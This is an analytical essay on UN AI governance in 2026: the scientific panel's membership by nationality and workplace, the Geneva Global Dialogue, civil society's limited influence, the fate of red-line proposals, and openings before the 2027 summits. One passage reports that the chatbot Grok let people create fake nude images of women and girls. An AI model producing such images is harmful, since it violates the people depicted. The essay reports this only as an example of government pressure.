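### The UN's panel of 40 scientists

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses its members more openly than most bodies in this field. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and the UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality.

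In March the panel's members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel must publish a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It cannot make rules or recommend particular policies, and the UN cannot edit its findings.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 members who are nationals of Global South countries other than China, if Singapore and Turkey are included, and two who are Chinese.

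| | Global South, without China | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Members by nationality | 19 | 8 |
| Of these, based at a university in Europe or North America | 6 | 4 |
| Of these, place of work not given | 3 | 1 |
| Of these, with their main work in the Global South | 10 | 3 |

The six based abroad are Tegawendé Bissyandé from Burkina Faso, Adji Bousso Dieng from Senegal, Mennatallah El-Assady from Egypt, Hoda Heidari from Iran, Rita Orji from Nigeria and Alvitta Ottley from Saint Kitts and Nevis. The ten include Ressa, who is also a professor at Columbia University in New York.

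African nationals hold a fifth of the panel's seats, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. Three members are known to work in Africa, including the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The two counts differ because the selection rule sets limits by nationality but not by employer, and because many African and Asian scientists with the strongest publication records have moved to richer universities. Selecting for both outstanding expertise and a wide range of nationalities tends to favour these scientists.

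Neither count is enough alone. Bissyandé works in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, so counting him as a European would be misleading. But a professor working in Pittsburgh or Zürich has less daily contact with how people in their home country use AI. The UN could publish both counts for the next panel at almost no cost.

Two of the ten, Balaraman Ravindran and Vukosi Marivate, also work with the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, so they can take its evidence directly to the panel. Companies have similar access through the members employed by Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the one from Microsoft. Members must disclose conflicts of interest but can keep their jobs.

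The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, culture and child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the United Nations (2026), the main difficulty for governments is that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

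This wide scope lets the panel cover subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped, such as bias and privacy. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, some participants at a meeting in Geneva the following week were still disappointed with the preliminary report. They thought it put opportunities first and lacked detail on risks that depend on local conditions. The first full report is due in 2027 and will show whether ten members working in the South can change that.

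Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so one scientist leads both of the main global assessments. The safety report's advisers come from over 30 countries and international organisations, but that total mostly reflects how many of them sent someone. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the report's writers by nationality and workplace like the one above. Such a breakdown would be useful because the writers decide which studies to include, while an adviser may only comment on a draft.

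### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is open to every member state. Companies, universities and civil-society groups can also register, under arrangements that may change between sessions. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the Dialogue.

Outsiders had their best chance to contribute before the meeting. The co-chairs spent about six months consulting people online, in person and in writing, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs also asked how the Dialogue should work, so respondents could try to influence its design as well as comment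 on its subjects.

In the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Group of 77's emphasis on development is therefore probably a poor guide to the priorities of researchers and civil society in the Global South.

The UN also invited governments and others to apply to lead one of the four themes. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the discussion of safe and trustworthy AI with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. Leading a theme is more influential than speaking on a panel, and a Southern research institute could apply to do so next time.

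Published attendance figures for the Dialogue differ even more than Delhi's. On the first day Tammsaar said there were more than 4,000 participants, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two days later he put the totals at 2,200 participants and over 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' official summary lists more than 3,000 participants, over 1,000 organisations and delegations from 163 countries. The UN's own website also gives 163 countries, so that is the best figure to use. The participant totals may differ because they count registrations, overall attendance or attendance on a given day, but nobody has explained the differences.

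The Dialogue reached many governments that earlier forums had missed. The UN's advisory body had found that 118 member states took part in none of seven AI initiatives, which left 75 in at least one. At least 88 of the 163 delegations in Geneva therefore came from the 118, assuming that every delegation represented a member state. Sending a delegation takes less commitment than joining an initiative, but these governments heard the scientific panel present its findings.

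The United States was absent or took little part. Aneja and Gupta see this as a serious gap because so many frontier AI companies are American. They also complain that participants rarely identified who was responsible for a harm and largely left out the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance.

At the meeting on 8 July, participants asked how the organisers had chosen speakers and used submissions. They described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. She thought the regional consultations had worked better for that reason.

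The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, and its main product is the co-chairs' summary. López said this summary and the panel's report would be the foundation for the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments are due to decide on "common understandings" of AI governance that year, so a sentence in the 2026 summary could end up in a text they adopt.

### The participation paradox

Civil society's experience since Bletchley fits the "paradox of participation" that *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) described before the summits began. In this paradox, institutions can include people from the Global South, even in fair proportions, while the harms those people suffer continue. This happens when the same groups keep the money and the power to set agendas and make decisions. Png, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared it to *gatopardismo*, or calling for revolutionary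 change while altering only the surface.

Png still sees three roles for Southern groups: challenging forums that exclude people, explaining how risks work in particular places, and building alternatives, such as cooperation between Southern countries. She also rejects the idea that the South has always had to follow international rules made elsewhere, citing research on norms that began in the South.

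In April 2026, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi described a "participation paradox" in which summits increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. To fix this, they proposed a secretariat, a public record of what happens to promises, and sessions in which officials, companies and campaigners deliberate together.

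If the 2026 version is right, better procedures could solve the problem. Png's version is more pessimistic, because a forum could adopt them all and still leave data workers in Nairobi on the same pay. It is also harder to disprove, since almost any remaining harm could count as support for it. The 2026 version comes from the two organisations that run MAP-AI. They know the summits well, but their project depends on the belief that more participation helps.

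The 2026 version is easier to test, by following a proposal from civil society to the final text.

### What happened to the red lines

The call for red lines is a good proposal to follow because campaigners raised it at every stage of the Geneva process.

1. In May 2026 the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked in its written submission for recommendations on prohibited practices.
2. On 3 July Global Partners Digital (2026) called on the co-chairs to include red lines in the Dialogue's official outcomes.
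3. During the Dialogue, panellists said that human rights principles must become concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines, according to eTrade for all.
4. On 31 July five coalitions asked for specific wording. They wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria", with examples that included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted a precautionary approach to be the baseline for all AI development.
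5. By late September the co-chairs had published their summary.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI has great promise as well as risks; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

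None of the four areas of agreement mentions a prohibition, a moratorium or precaution. The full summary also describes the discussions, so it may include red lines as something participants wanted, but governments are most likely to build on the areas of agreement in New York. The third area, on human rights, is the closest to what the coalitions asked for, though governments would probably have agreed to it anyway.

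This proposal reached the second of the four levels of participation set out at the beginning, being heard. It was raised at a UN meeting within about two months of being submitted in writing, which would have been impossible at Bletchley. It was not included in the agreed points, as expected from the 2026 version of the paradox.

One ambitious proposal cannot settle the matter. Several of the red lines would restrict governments' own activities, such as watching crowds or using AI in weapons, so governments had reason to resist. The same coalitions also asked the UN to help Southern participants get visas and to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These smaller requests will be a fairer test, and people attending in May can check whether the UN met them.

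### The organisers' reply

The people who run these forums point out that governments still have to agree, however many other people take part. The co-chairs cannot report that governments agree just because campaigners do. They had two days, a format set by the General Assembly, and 193 member states with very different interests. Tammsaar said they could not "do everything in 2 days".

This is a fair defence of the four points. A summary that announced agreement on banning certain weapons would have been false, and governments that felt misrepresented might have refused to use it as a starting point in 2027. But the defence does not explain why people could not find out how the organisers had used their submissions. A table showing each proposal, who supported it and what the co-chairs did with it would not need anyone's agreement.

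The coalitions also argued that a 2024 General Assembly resolution already supported limits on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. If so, the co-chairs could have repeated language that every government had accepted.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that countries need not wait until all 193 agree, because groups of willing governments have often moved first on climate and human rights. She cited India's response when the chatbot Grok allowed people to make fake nude images of women and girls. India made clear that it would not accept the feature in its market, and the company soon disabled it.

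Baerbock's account is brief and mentions only India, so it does not show how much other pressure the company faced. Still, it describes a Southern government helping to change a decision, the highest of the four levels, without a summit or a UN text. Few countries have a market as large as India's. For a country like Malawi, the nearest equivalent would be a joint position with its neighbours.

Some of the organisers want to change the UN process too. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) acknowledges the constraints of working at the UN but proposes steps the UN could take at once. The scientific panel would get a formal channel into the Dialogue. A trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate scientists, would pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups that have little money to take part. The fund would make attendance fairer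 but would not give anyone a say over the text.

### Openings before Geneva in 2027

The next AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the Dialogue in New York. Swiss official Rémy Friedmann said in July that the hosts want to connect existing communities rather than create new ones, and to involve outsiders from the start. Tech Policy Press warns that participation from the Global South could fall as the summits return to Europe. Groups that want to influence the summit's outcome have several opportunities to do so before it begins.

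MAP-AI set up three working groups in autumn 2026, on safe and trusted AI, global governance and infrastructure. They meet online monthly from October to June and will write proposals for both New York and Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (2026) names two leaders for each group, drawn from six organisations. Five of these have already appeared in these debates: Digital Futures Lab, Data Privacy Brasil, Global Partners Digital, Research ICT Africa and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The sixth is the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

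Applications to join closed on 22 September, but an organisation that missed the deadline can still send evidence to the leaders. Urvashi Aneja co-leads the group on safety, which covers testing methods, incident reports and what counts as unacceptable risk. A file of dangerous AI answers in Hausa would be useful for all three topics. Members are unpaid, so organisations with salaried staff will find it easier to keep attending. Neither the UN nor Switzerland has to accept what the members write.

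The Citizens' Track is less developed but more unusual. Its organisers want to support hundreds of community assemblies around the world, where people learn about AI and say what they want from it. The results would enter official meetings through "docking points", agreed points in the process where someone must receive them. At the July session on the idea, participants advised the organisers to go where people already meet and to follow local customs for discussion. Without docking points, officials could ignore the results, so the organisers need a written commitment to at least one from the UN or the Swiss government before they ask people to take part.

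The scientific panel is the best opening for researchers with results. It mainly reviews existing research, though it may also consult outside experts informally and publish short briefs on particular subjects. Unpublished findings, including those emailed privately to a company, are therefore much less likely to count. The doctors in Kano and a university partner would do better to publish their Hausa results early in 2027, with the prompts and failure rates, and then send them to a panel member who works on African languages.

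Researchers should also plan for an early deadline. If the Swiss hosts follow Delhi's timetable, governments will have settled the declaration about a week before the summit opens. The New York meeting in early May could then be the last large meeting where a Nigerian researcher can talk to officials still working on the text. Nigeria did not endorse the Delhi declaration, so its diplomats may be less involved in drafting the next one, and the researcher might have more luck with Kenyan or Swiss diplomats.
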